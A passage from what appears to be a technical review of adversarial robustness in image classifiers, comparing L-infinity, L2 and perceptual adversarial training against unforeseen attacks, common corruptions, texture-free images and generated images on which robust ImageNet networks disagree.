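| L-infinity, 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
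| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

(The L2 budgets are also on the 0 to 255 scale, so 4,800 is about 18.8 in the units used for L2 elsewhere.)

From budget 1 to budget 4, UAR against L-infinity and mUAR both rise, so what the network learns from L-infinity noise also helps against warping, snow and the other attacks. Between 4 and 32, UAR against L-infinity rises another 16 points, but mUAR falls by 10.5. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the network starts to fit L-infinity distortions heavily at the cost of generalisation. Anyone who tested only with L-infinity attacks would rate the budget-32 network among the best of the group.

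Memorised photographs can't account for the pattern, because these are validation pictures and UAR against L-infinity rose on them.

### How much of the fall is lost clean accuracy

A simpler explanation is that clean accuracy drops from 83.9% to 70.8% between budgets 4 and 32, which alone would lower accuracy under attack. If accuracy under every attack had fallen in proportion to clean accuracy, mUAR would have dropped from 42.3 to 37.6 at budget 16 and to 35.7 at budget 32. The actual scores are 37.5 and 31.8. By this rough calculation, lost clean accuracy accounts for the whole decline up to budget 16 and more than half of it at budget 32.

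The calculation probably overstates the effect of clean accuracy, though. The first images a network starts to misclassify are likely to be hard ones, which it would have got wrong under most attacks anyway. The results for the L2 networks support this. The one trained at 4,800 classifies only 68.3% of clean images correctly, fewer than any of the L-infinity networks, but still has an mUAR of 50.5. Training at 4,800 instead of 1,200 lowered clean accuracy by 14 points and raised mUAR.

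Robustness to L2 attacks gives the clearest sign of specialisation. For the L-infinity networks, it falls 43%, from 73.6 at budget 4 to 41.9 at budget 32, while clean accuracy falls only 16%. This supports the paper's interpretation, but mainly at budgets well above the 4/255 that RobustBench uses. At 4/255, a network's mUAR is still at its peak.

Even the budget-32 network has an mUAR of 31.8, far above the 14.0 from normal training. It also beats AugMix, which mixes simple random alterations of each training picture and scored 23.2, the highest of the methods Kang and colleagues tried without adversarial training. Heavy L-infinity training reduces a network's gains but does not eliminate them.

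L2 training raised UAR substantially against every attack except Fog, so robustness to pixel noise doesn't seem to extend to fog. Fog isn't especially hard to learn, since networks trained on it still reached 64.7% at the largest size, higher than for any of the other seven attacks.

### Other attacks cause specialisation too

L-infinity noise isn't unusual in this respect. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier, smaller experiment that ran 32 attacks of five types on ResNet-50s trained on the same 100 classes. Training against strong warping (Elastic) made the networks better at resisting strong warping but worse at resisting all four other types. L2 training also transferred better than L-infinity training. L2 networks did slightly worse against L-infinity attacks but better against L1, JPEG and Elastic across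 the whole range of useful budgets, so the result didn't depend on how the L2 and L-infinity budgets were matched.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports more extreme cases, on a much easier task than full ImageNet. A network trained against Snow classified 92.0% of pictures correctly under Snow attacks, but only 30.1% under Gabor attacks, 0.05% under L2 attacks and none under L-infinity attacks. Training on weather-like attacks evidently doesn't produce general robustness either. The network trained against JPEG did much better on pixel noise, classifying 56.5% correctly under L2 attacks and 21.5% under L-infinity attacks.

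The obvious remedy is to train against two attacks at once. Kang and colleagues did so with Tramèr and Boneh's MAX method. Combining L-infinity with L2 doubled the cost of training and raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. Adding L-infinity to training against L1 or Elastic always lowered robustness to the original attack:

| Training | UAR against L-infinity | UAR against the other attack |
|---|---|---|
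| L1 at 306,000 | 59 | 87 (L1) |
| The same, plus L-infinity at 8 | 44 | 62 (L1) |
| Elastic at 2 | 37 | 68 (Elastic) |
| The same, plus L-infinity at 4 | 68 | 63 (Elastic) |
| Elastic at 4 | 36 | 81 (Elastic) |
| The same, plus L-infinity at 8 | 35 | 65 (Elastic) |
| Elastic at 8 | 31 | 91 (Elastic) |
| The same, plus L-infinity at 16 | 69 | 43 (Elastic) |

With L1, the extra training didn't even help against L-infinity attacks, at this size or at two smaller ones. That looks more like a training failure than a real conflict between the two goals, and Croce and Hein later trained a single network to resist both kinds of attack. With Elastic, two of the three combined networks became far more robust to L-infinity attacks, but the one trained at the largest sizes lost more than half its robustness to warping.

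The conflict may be harder to avoid between pixel noise and large-scale changes. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared methods for joint training against L-infinity noise and colour shifts on CIFAR-100. One method kept 25.5% accuracy under noise, as good as training on noise alone, but only 2.9% under the colour attack. Another scored 4.7% under noise and 30.3% under the colour attack. The paper's own method, which sorts incoming pictures by type of attack and sends each type to a different part of the network, reached 13.6% under noise and 37.4% under the colour attack. It therefore still lost nearly half the accuracy under noise that the first method kept. The paper attributes the conflict to a difference between the attacks, since pixel noise is mostly fine detail while a colour shift changes the whole picture evenly. Learning to ignore one restricts how the network can use its input,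 which can make it more sensitive to the other.

### The enlarged benchmark on full ImageNet

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues enlarged the benchmark in 2023 and kept its original title, although the work also goes by *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*. The new version has 19 attacks and covers all 1,000 classes. Its main score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight of those attacks at a medium size, so it isn't comparable with mUAR.

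Revised versions of JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor remain among the eight, and Fog moves to a reserve list. The four additions are Wood, which overlays rings like wood grain; Glitch, which greys the picture and shifts its colours in horizontal bars; Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons; and Pixel, which makes the picture blocky. People labelled 91.2% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean ones.

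| Network and training | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | JPEG | Elastic | Snow | Gabor | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 17.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 39.7% | 11.9% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 13.9% |
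| ConvNeXt-B, L-infinity at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 39.0% | 23.8% | 30.2% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| ViT-B, L-infinity at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 52.6% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 19.5% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L, standard | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 19.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues found that raising the L-infinity budget from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255 lifted a ResNet-50's UA2 from 6.4% to 7.9% and 10.0%, even as clean accuracy fell from 69.1% to 54.5%. The decline in the older ImageNet-100 experiment began only beyond 8/255, so the two results don't contradict each other.

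They recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but on these figures its whole advantage for ResNet-50 comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity network averages 10.4% and the L2 network 10.2%. JPEG may be similar to L2 noise, because its transform largely preserves a perturbation's Euclidean length but not its largest single change. The 2025 network's resistance to L2 attacks after training on JPEG is consistent with this. L-infinity training does not always leave a network weak to JPEG, since the L-infinity-trained ViT-B in the table withstood it on 52.6% of pictures.

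How much adversarial training helps depends on the baseline network. A standard ConvNeXt the same size as the robust ConvNeXt-B has a UA2 of 9.7%, less than half the robust network's score. The gain is smaller for ResNet-50. CutMix augmentation alone reaches 6.1%, close to the 7.9% from adversarial training at 4/255, with nearly 15 points more clean accuracy. The larger ConvNeXt-V2-L has no L-infinity robustness but beats the robust ConvNeXt-B on Elastic and Gabor. It had more pretraining data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

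Large networks may also be less robust than their scores on this benchmark suggest. The highest score in the main results table, 27.7%, belongs to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels or adversarial training. Its accuracy was 15.3% under L-infinity PGD at 4/255, but two of AutoAttack's components reduced it to 0.0%. The eight unforeseen attacks search with ordinary PGD, so they could miss weaknesses in the same way.

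Kaufmann and colleagues also ran the eight distortions with random settings. The standard ResNet-50 then averaged 55.2% accuracy and the L-infinity network 40.6%, although the L-infinity network did better under attack. Each network kept about 73 or 74% of its clean accuracy. For this pair, adversarial training helps when an attacker chooses the settings but not when they are random.

Full-ImageNet tests from 2025 and 2026 are less directly relevant to the question. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked a robust ConvNeXt-L with a universal pattern, which works across pictures and was prepared on a different model. The attack made the model assign 5.9% of pictures to the attacker's chosen class, compared with at most 2.6% for four rival methods. This mostly tests whether an attack transfers between models. *NAPPure* (2025) tested blurring, warping and a patch in the middle of the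 picture on 512 ImageNet photographs, but it used purification as the defence instead of adversarial training. Researchers still commonly choose robust models by their L-infinity accuracy. Reznik and colleagues, for example, took 17 of their models from the 24 highest-ranked on RobustBench.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of adding attacks one by one, training could allow any change that people would hardly notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, did this by replacing the norm in the training objective with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. LPIPS runs both pictures through a network and compares what happens inside it:

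$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ contains the features from the network's layers, rescaled so that larger layers don't dominate. A slight warp changes many pixel values a lot but these features only a little, so its LPIPS distance is small and its L2 distance is large. In one study, LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an older network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how noticeable people found different attacks.

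The attack then searches for the image that most favours a wrong class while keeping $d$ within a limit. It subtracts a penalty from its objective whenever $d$ exceeds that limit. In the version called PAT-self, the network being trained also supplies the features for measuring distance. Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100 with five attacks, at sizes that people found about equally noticeable.

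| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT-self | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The last column counts only images that the model classifies correctly under every attack, so the score is limited by the model's accuracy on its worst attack. PAT does slightly worse than L2 training on the first three attacks and much better on warping and recolouring. PAT training used none of these attacks, so the result looks like real generalisation.

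In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) object that the LPIPS limit already contains a large portion of the changes used in the tests. On their stricter definition, an attack is unforeseen only if it can make every change allowed in training and others as well. PAT would then owe its success to training on a wider set of changes, not to generalising better from a narrow one. Results on the enlarged benchmark give this some support. On ImageNet-100, with attacks chosen independently of PAT, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 of 17.5% for L-infinity training, 25.0% for L2 and 26.2% for PAT, whose lead over L2 training had shrunk to 1.2 points. PAT is also vulnerable within its own limit. The strongest LPIPS attack that Laidlaw and colleagues tried left PAT-self with 2.4% accuracy.

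Dai and colleagues approached the problem through the network's features. Let $h(x)$ be the features of a picture, and let the *variation* $V(h, T)$ be the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of a picture, averaged over pictures. They prove that moving from the training attack $S$ to a broader attack $T$ raises the expected worst-case loss by at most

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho \, \sigma \, V(h, T)$$

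where $\rho$ and $\sigma$ limit how steeply the loss and the final classifier can change. Nobody can compute $V(h, T)$ in advance for an unknown attack, so their method penalises variation under $S$ and relies on the two being linked. They prove such a link only for linear features and attacks limited by norms, and they warn that the bound can be loose.

On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty raised the share of images that an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 classified correctly under every test attack from 25.7% to 31.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 80.6% to 78.0%. Kaufmann and colleagues found that adding it to PAT on ImageNet-100 raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

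## Corrupted, texture-free and generated images

Kang and colleagues' fog and snow attacks are still optimized to harm the network as much as possible. Chen and colleagues tested robust and standard networks without an attack, using images with ordinary corruption, without texture, or with the shapes broken up. A silhouette, which has no texture, contains no faint pixel noise, so a network that had only learned to ignore such noise should do no better on one than a standard network.

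The tests covered ResNet-50 and two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The robust versions were all trained on PGD images with an L2 budget of 3. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by a larger proportion in the older networks than in ResNet-50, from 56.52% to 39.83% for AlexNet and from 69.78% to 43.57% for GoogLeNet.

### Shape and texture preference

Geirhos and colleagues had earlier made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, to test whether a network answers "cat" from the shape or "elephant" from the texture. Chen and colleagues dropped 80 pictures in which shape and texture indicated the same category. They then grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the test's 16 broad categories and counted how often each network's answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture.

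The standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 22.20% of the counted pictures and the robust one in 70.36%. The share rose from 26.39% to 65.32% for AlexNet and from 25.08% to 65.56% for GoogLeNet.

These percentages leave out every picture that the network classified as neither the shape nor the texture (between 323 and 531 of the 1,200, depending on the network), so they are not accuracies. A network's shape preference could therefore rise just because it got worse at recognising textures.

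Recent work also questions what the test measures. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that it shows which cue determines the answer when shape and texture disagree, which they rarely do in ordinary photographs. A network that answers "elephant" may still have detected the cat's outline. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. It found no built-in texture bias in convolutional networks, but a strong reliance on local shape (the shapes of small parts of an object). This method is also limited, because weakening a cue doesn't remove it completely.

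Adversarial training clearly changed which cue the networks rely on when the two conflict. Testing what they can do with one cue alone requires images that lack the other.

### Removing one cue at a time

Chen and colleagues made four kinds of altered picture from ImageNet's validation photographs:

- **Scrambled.** They cut each picture into a grid of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 patches and shuffled the patches, which breaks up the object's overall shape.
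- **Stylised.** An algorithm repainted the picture in a random style, which replaces the original textures.
- **Black-and-white.** Every pixel became either black or white, with no greys.
- **Silhouette.** A second network marked the outline of the object, leaving a plain filled shape.

They also used ImageNet-C, which covers 15 common corruptions. They tested each pair of networks only on altered versions of photographs that both networks had classified correctly when clean.

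| Altered pictures | AlexNet: standard / robust | GoogLeNet: standard / robust | ResNet-50: standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common corruptions | 35.06% / 44.94% | 58.27% / 38.76% | 56.92% / 48.80% |
| Scrambled | 34.59% / 16.92% | 49.74% / 31.15% | 58.04% / 34.46% |
| Stylised | 6.31% / 9.11% | 13.74% / 12.54% | 10.68% / 15.62% |
| Black-and-white | 20.08% / 35.25% | 43.48% / 44.55% | 16.96% / 53.89% |
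| Silhouette | 7.72% / 9.30% | 10.17% / 24.12% | 3.95% / 22.30% |

The ResNet-50 column is consistent with the robust network needing the object's overall shape and coping much better without texture. Tolerance of faint noise does not easily explain its 37-point lead on black-and-white pictures, because turning a photograph black and white changes most pixel values by far more than any PGD perturbation in its training.

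According to the paper's summary, robust networks do better than standard ones on all three kinds of texture-free picture, but the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on stylised pictures and only one percentage point better on black-and-white ones. The standard GoogLeNet follows texture about as often as the standard ResNet-50, yet it recognises 43.48% of the black-and-white pictures and ResNet-50 only 16.96%. Shape preference is evidently a poor predictor of how well a network recognises pictures without texture, and the large gain for ResNet-50 is due in large part to its standard version's poor results.

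The robust networks score higher on silhouettes in all three cases, though the scoring is lenient. Any ImageNet class within the right broad category counts as correct, so a network can label a sandpiper silhouette as some other bird and still be marked right. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, and a network that tends to answer with a bird when it is unsure would get some silhouettes right without recognising much. Silhouettes also remove the background, which some networks rely on.

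The results are most consistent for scrambled images, on which standard networks scored between 1.6 and 2.04 times as high as robust ones. Chen and colleagues explain the standard networks' success by noting that shuffling patches leaves textures intact. Shuffling also preserves small shapes such as an eye or a wheel, so the result fits a reliance on local shape equally well. Either way, adversarial training made the networks less able to recognise an object from its pieces.

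### An average that hides the differences

The results were most mixed on common corruptions. The paper describes the robust networks as equal to or worse than the standard ones, but AlexNet gained almost 10 points from adversarial training, while GoogLeNet lost almost 20 and ResNet-50 lost 8.

The selection of photographs probably favours the standard networks, which could account for part of the loss. But it should favour the standard AlexNet nearly as much as the standard GoogLeNet, so it can't explain why adversarial training helped one architecture and hurt the other.

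A stronger shape preference doesn't guarantee robustness to corruptions either. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) cites an augmentation method that made networks prefer shape without making them more robust to common corruptions. All three of Chen and colleagues' robust networks preferred shape, but two of them became worse at handling corruptions.

The 15 corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, as well as fog, snow and changes in contrast. An average over corruptions this varied can hide large gains on some and large losses on others.

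### Smoother filters

Chen and colleagues examined the inside of the networks to find out why they resist noise. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called *filters*, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the results. Filters whose weights change gradually across the grid block more fine-grained noise than filters whose weights change abruptly.

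In an invented example, a row of four pixels has an edge in the middle, where the brightness rises from 100 to 120. The noise alternates between adding 4 and subtracting 4 from one pixel to the next.

| | Pixel values | Output of a smooth filter (−½, −½, ½, ½) | Output of a jagged filter (−½, ½, −½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100, 100, 120, 120 | 20 | 0 |
| With noise | 104, 96, 124, 116 | 20 | −8 |

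The smooth filter detects the edge and gives the same output with and without the noise. The jagged filter misses the edge and responds to the noise.

*Total variation* measures this smoothness by adding up the differences between neighbouring weights. It is 1 for the smooth filter and 3 for the jagged one. Averaged over all convolutional layers, adversarial training lowered total variation from 110.20 to 63.59 in AlexNet and from 36.53 to 22.79 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 it rose slightly, from 18.35 to 19.96, which contradicts the paper's claim that robust filters are much smoother on average. However, the filters in ResNet-50's first layer, where the proposed mechanism mainly operates, did become smoother.

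To test the mechanism, Chen and colleagues gave standard and robust versions of AlexNet clean photographs and copies with mild random noise. In the standard version, the noise passed through the first layer and made its output more jagged, while the robust version's first-layer output stayed about as smooth as it was for the clean photographs. The robust network had never trained on random noise, so what it learned applies a little beyond PGD noise.

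But this is only a correlation, because they did not smooth the filters of a standard network to see whether its robustness improved. Smooth filters also can't be the only reason robust networks resist PGD.

Research on the visual cortex is consistent with this. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* tested networks on striped patches with ten stripe widths and found that robust networks responded to broader stripes than other networks. Their preferences were closer to those of V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision.

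### Simpler detectors

Chen and colleagues studied units deeper in the networks with Network Dissection, which compares the places in a picture where a unit is active with outlines that people have drawn around some 1,400 objects, textures, colours and other concepts. It then labels the unit with the concept that fits best.

Adversarial training moved the units' labels towards simpler concepts. GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors for parts of objects. AlexNet lost 30 dog detectors, 13 cat detectors and 11 person detectors, and gained 40 sky detectors and 12 ceiling detectors. Each of its units also responded to fewer concepts, on average 22.43 instead of 26.07. The paper suggests that this leaves an attacker fewer ways to activate a unit wrongly, but it doesn't test this.

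It seems odd that networks that rely more on shape have more texture detectors. To investigate, Chen and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and counted how many of the network's predictions on the cat-with-elephant-skin pictures changed. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture detector affected texture-based predictions almost twice as much as shape-based ones. In the robust AlexNet, it affected both about equally. One "spiralled" detector in the standard network also helped it recognise clocks and wheels by their round outlines. A unit's label describes what activates it, but not everything the rest of the network uses it for.

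Very similar changes appear without any PGD noise. Chen and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained only on stylised pictures. It followed shape 81.37% of the time and had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than a standard network. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it followed texture 79.7% of the time and regained object detectors.

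This suggests that the robust networks' preference for shape is not specific to PGD. Random repainting and PGD perturbations have little in common except that both make fine surface detail unreliable. Plausibly, networks learn to rely on texture because it helps them classify ImageNet's clean photographs, and they shift to coarser cues whenever training makes texture less useful.

### Why noise and fog have different effects

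Smooth filters also suggest why robust networks might cope well with some corruptions and badly with others. Any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths. Wide stripes have a low *frequency* and carry gradual changes, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon. Stripes one or two pixels wide have a high frequency and carry grain and sharp edges. The alternating noise in the filter example has the highest frequency possible in a row of pixels.

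*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) sorts the common corruptions by the frequencies they affect. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. Blur removes high frequencies, while fog and changes in contrast mainly affect low ones. A network that relies less on high frequencies should therefore suffer less from noise and blur, but it has to rely more on low frequencies, which makes it vulnerable when fog alters them.

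The best breakdown of results for an adversarially trained network comes from CIFAR-10, not ImageNet. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested the robust network that Mądry and colleagues released. The figures are averages over five levels of corruption severity.

| Corruption, CIFAR-10 | Standard network | Robust network | Change in points |
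|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | +15.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | +6.8 |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | −0.7 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | +8.2 |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 |

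The robust network scores about nine points lower than the standard network on clean images, at roughly 87% against 96%. That gap accounts for the whole loss on brightness, but only about half of the loss on fog. The robust network was 8.2 points behind with the lightest fog, about as much as on clean images, and 32.4 points behind with the thickest, at 44.17% against 76.58%. On the most severe contrast change, it scored 55.29% and the standard network scored 85.66%.

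Even whether adversarial training helps on average depends on the measure. The robust network had higher mean accuracy over all the corruptions than the standard network. But when Yin and colleagues divided its error on each corruption by the standard network's error and averaged the ratios, it was 8% worse. Ratios give a lot of weight to corruptions that a standard network handles almost perfectly, such as brightness.

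Yin and colleagues write that Ford and colleagues saw similar trade-offs on ImageNet-C. But the only ImageNet networks Ford and colleagues tested were trained with random noise. They say they could not study adversarial training on ImageNet because nobody had released a suitably robust network. The frequency explanation for adversarially trained ImageNet networks therefore rests largely on analogy and on Chen and colleagues' finding that robust networks, particularly AlexNet, can do better on high-frequency corruptions.

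Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet in ways that changed which frequencies the networks used. They trained one on images with random noise, one with a filter in front that removed high frequencies, and one with a filter that removed low frequencies.

| Test, ImageNet | Standard | Trained on random noise | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
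| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |

Removing high frequencies helped with noise and blur but hurt with contrast and fog, while removing low frequencies did the reverse. This is closer to a test of the smooth-filter mechanism than anything in Chen and colleagues' paper, because the filtering was deliberate. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that a network that loses high-frequency features also loses accuracy on clean pictures, as in the 5.4-point drop in the first row.

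Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view from neuroscience in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They attribute part of the robustness of networks with brain-like representations to a bias toward low frequencies.

### Where frequency stops explaining

Training a network on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption does not always protect it against that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise with the same mix of mostly low frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to added low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. Fog has a structure that random noise with the same frequencies lacks. Yin and colleagues also suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, since most of a photograph's content is in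 the low frequencies.

PGD noise is not always high-frequency. Yin and colleagues ran PGD against a standard and a robust CIFAR-10 network and measured the frequencies of the successful perturbations. The perturbations were spread over all frequencies for the standard network, but shifted towards low frequencies and looked more like the content of a photograph for the robust one.

This bears on whether robust models overfit to PGD's noise, because once a network blocks fine-grained changes, PGD can raise the loss only through coarser ones, and the network then trains on those. A network that had only learned to smooth its input would remain vulnerable to them. The measurement comes from CIFAR-10, but PGD works the same way on ImageNet.

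Results also depend on whether the corrupted images are compressed. The public ImageNet-C files went through JPEG compression after the corruption was added. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images with random noise added. It correctly classified 57% of images with the strongest Gaussian noise before compression, but only 10% after. On images with the strongest fog, it was 11.4 percentage points behind a standard network without compression and 2.5 points behind with it. Small differences between papers therefore mean little if the papers use different versions of ImageNet-C.

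Adversarial training doesn't always help with noise and blur. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) adjusted six kinds of ordinary image damage, including noise, blur, warping and occlusion, until each reduced a standard network's accuracy about as much as an adversarial attack did. They report that adversarial training lowered accuracy on the damaged images. Their five datasets were much smaller than ImageNet, and some contained only birds or only cars.

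### Random noise and worst-case noise

There is also a geometric reason to expect adversarial training to help against random noise. Suppose that the boundary between a network's right and wrong answers is flat near some picture. Ford and colleagues use the fact that the error rate in random noise then fixes the distance $d$ to the nearest error:

$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33 and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

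The noisy copies are much further away, typically at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for a picture with $n$ values, or 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. A network that makes almost no errors in heavy random noise can therefore still have an adversarial example more than 160 times closer to the picture than the noisy copies are. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the picture, which should also reduce errors in random noise.

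Ford and colleagues found that real networks came close to the formula, including ImageNet networks trained with and without noise. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most. Its nearest errors were further away than expected from its performance in random noise, so it had gained more against PGD than against noise. That could be mild specialisation, but they searched for the nearest errors with PGD, which may have missed some and made the distances look too large.

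A robust network for MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits, is a severe case of overfitting to a norm. It had apparently learned to turn grey values into black or white, which removes any perturbation within its L-infinity limit. In Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, it scored 78.2%, while a standard network scored 96.9%. With a fifth of the pixels corrupted by pepper noise, it scored 27.5% and the standard network 81.4%. Its strategy works on digits because they are already almost entirely black and white, but an ImageNet network can't do the same to photographs without losing much of the picture.

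### Pictures that robust networks disagree about

All the images so far began as photographs. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested robust ImageNet networks on generated images and compared the networks' predictions with people's answers. The networks were ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, the same four whose accuracies under PGD and AutoAttack appeared earlier.

The pictures came from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet that turns a list of numbers into a picture. For each picture, Reznik and colleagues chose two networks and two classes, such as lion and race car. A search algorithm then adjusted 130 numbers, two of which controlled the mixture of the classes, until one network classified the picture as a lion and the other as a race car, both with high confidence. The search needed no gradients, and it had no perturbation budget because there was no original photograph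 to stay close to.

Eight classes, including golden retriever, container ship and garbage truck, gave 56 ordered pairs. With six pairs of networks and three pictures for each combination, this made 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures by choosing between the two classes, and ten people saw each picture.

The networks agreed with the participants' choices about half the time:

| Network | Agreement with people on pictures made to target it |
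|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6% |

People were far more consistent with one another. The majority answer of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten agreed, each network's answer matched theirs only about half the time.

These figures are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, because the test fixes the average score at 50%. The two target networks always give opposite answers, and each participant has to choose one. If seven out of ten people see a lion, the network that answered "lion" scores 70% on that picture and the other scores 30%. The pair's average is 50% whatever people choose. Each network appears in the same number of pictures, so the average over all four is also 50%. Four networks that matched people on almost every ordinary picture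 would get the same average, because the search would find the rare pictures on which they differed.

The even spread is informative, though, because the method doesn't force each network to score 50%. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices were based on one network's outputs, with a realistic amount of disagreement between participants. That network then scored 85.5 to 87.9% on the pictures that targeted it. So a network that shared people's category boundaries would have stood out, and none of the four did.

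The two convolutional networks scored slightly higher than the two transformers on a second measure, which also accounts for how confident the networks and people were. On a scale from −1 to 1, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 0.102, while the transformers' scores were not clearly above zero.

Stronger evidence comes from testing 17 other robust networks on the same pictures. These networks weren't used to make the pictures, so their average wasn't held at 50%. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks' agreement with people was 17.3 points above chance, a little over half of the 31.3 points for people with one another.

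The networks also agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share an alternative interpretation of these pictures. Similarly, the original four networks agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0% of the time on pictures designed to make two of the other networks disagree, well above their scores on pictures that targeted them. Much of what the search found was therefore specific to the network it targeted.

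Even the 14-point gap may be larger than the difference on ordinary pictures, because Reznik and colleagues kept only pictures on which two robust networks disagreed. Many of those pictures are probably also difficult for other networks with similar training.

The gap provides little evidence about whether adversarial training caused the mismatch, because the experiment included no standard networks, which might have done worse. In 2020, Golan and colleagues compared standard and robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using images on which a network of each kind disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust one. Reznik and colleagues report no equivalent result for ImageNet.

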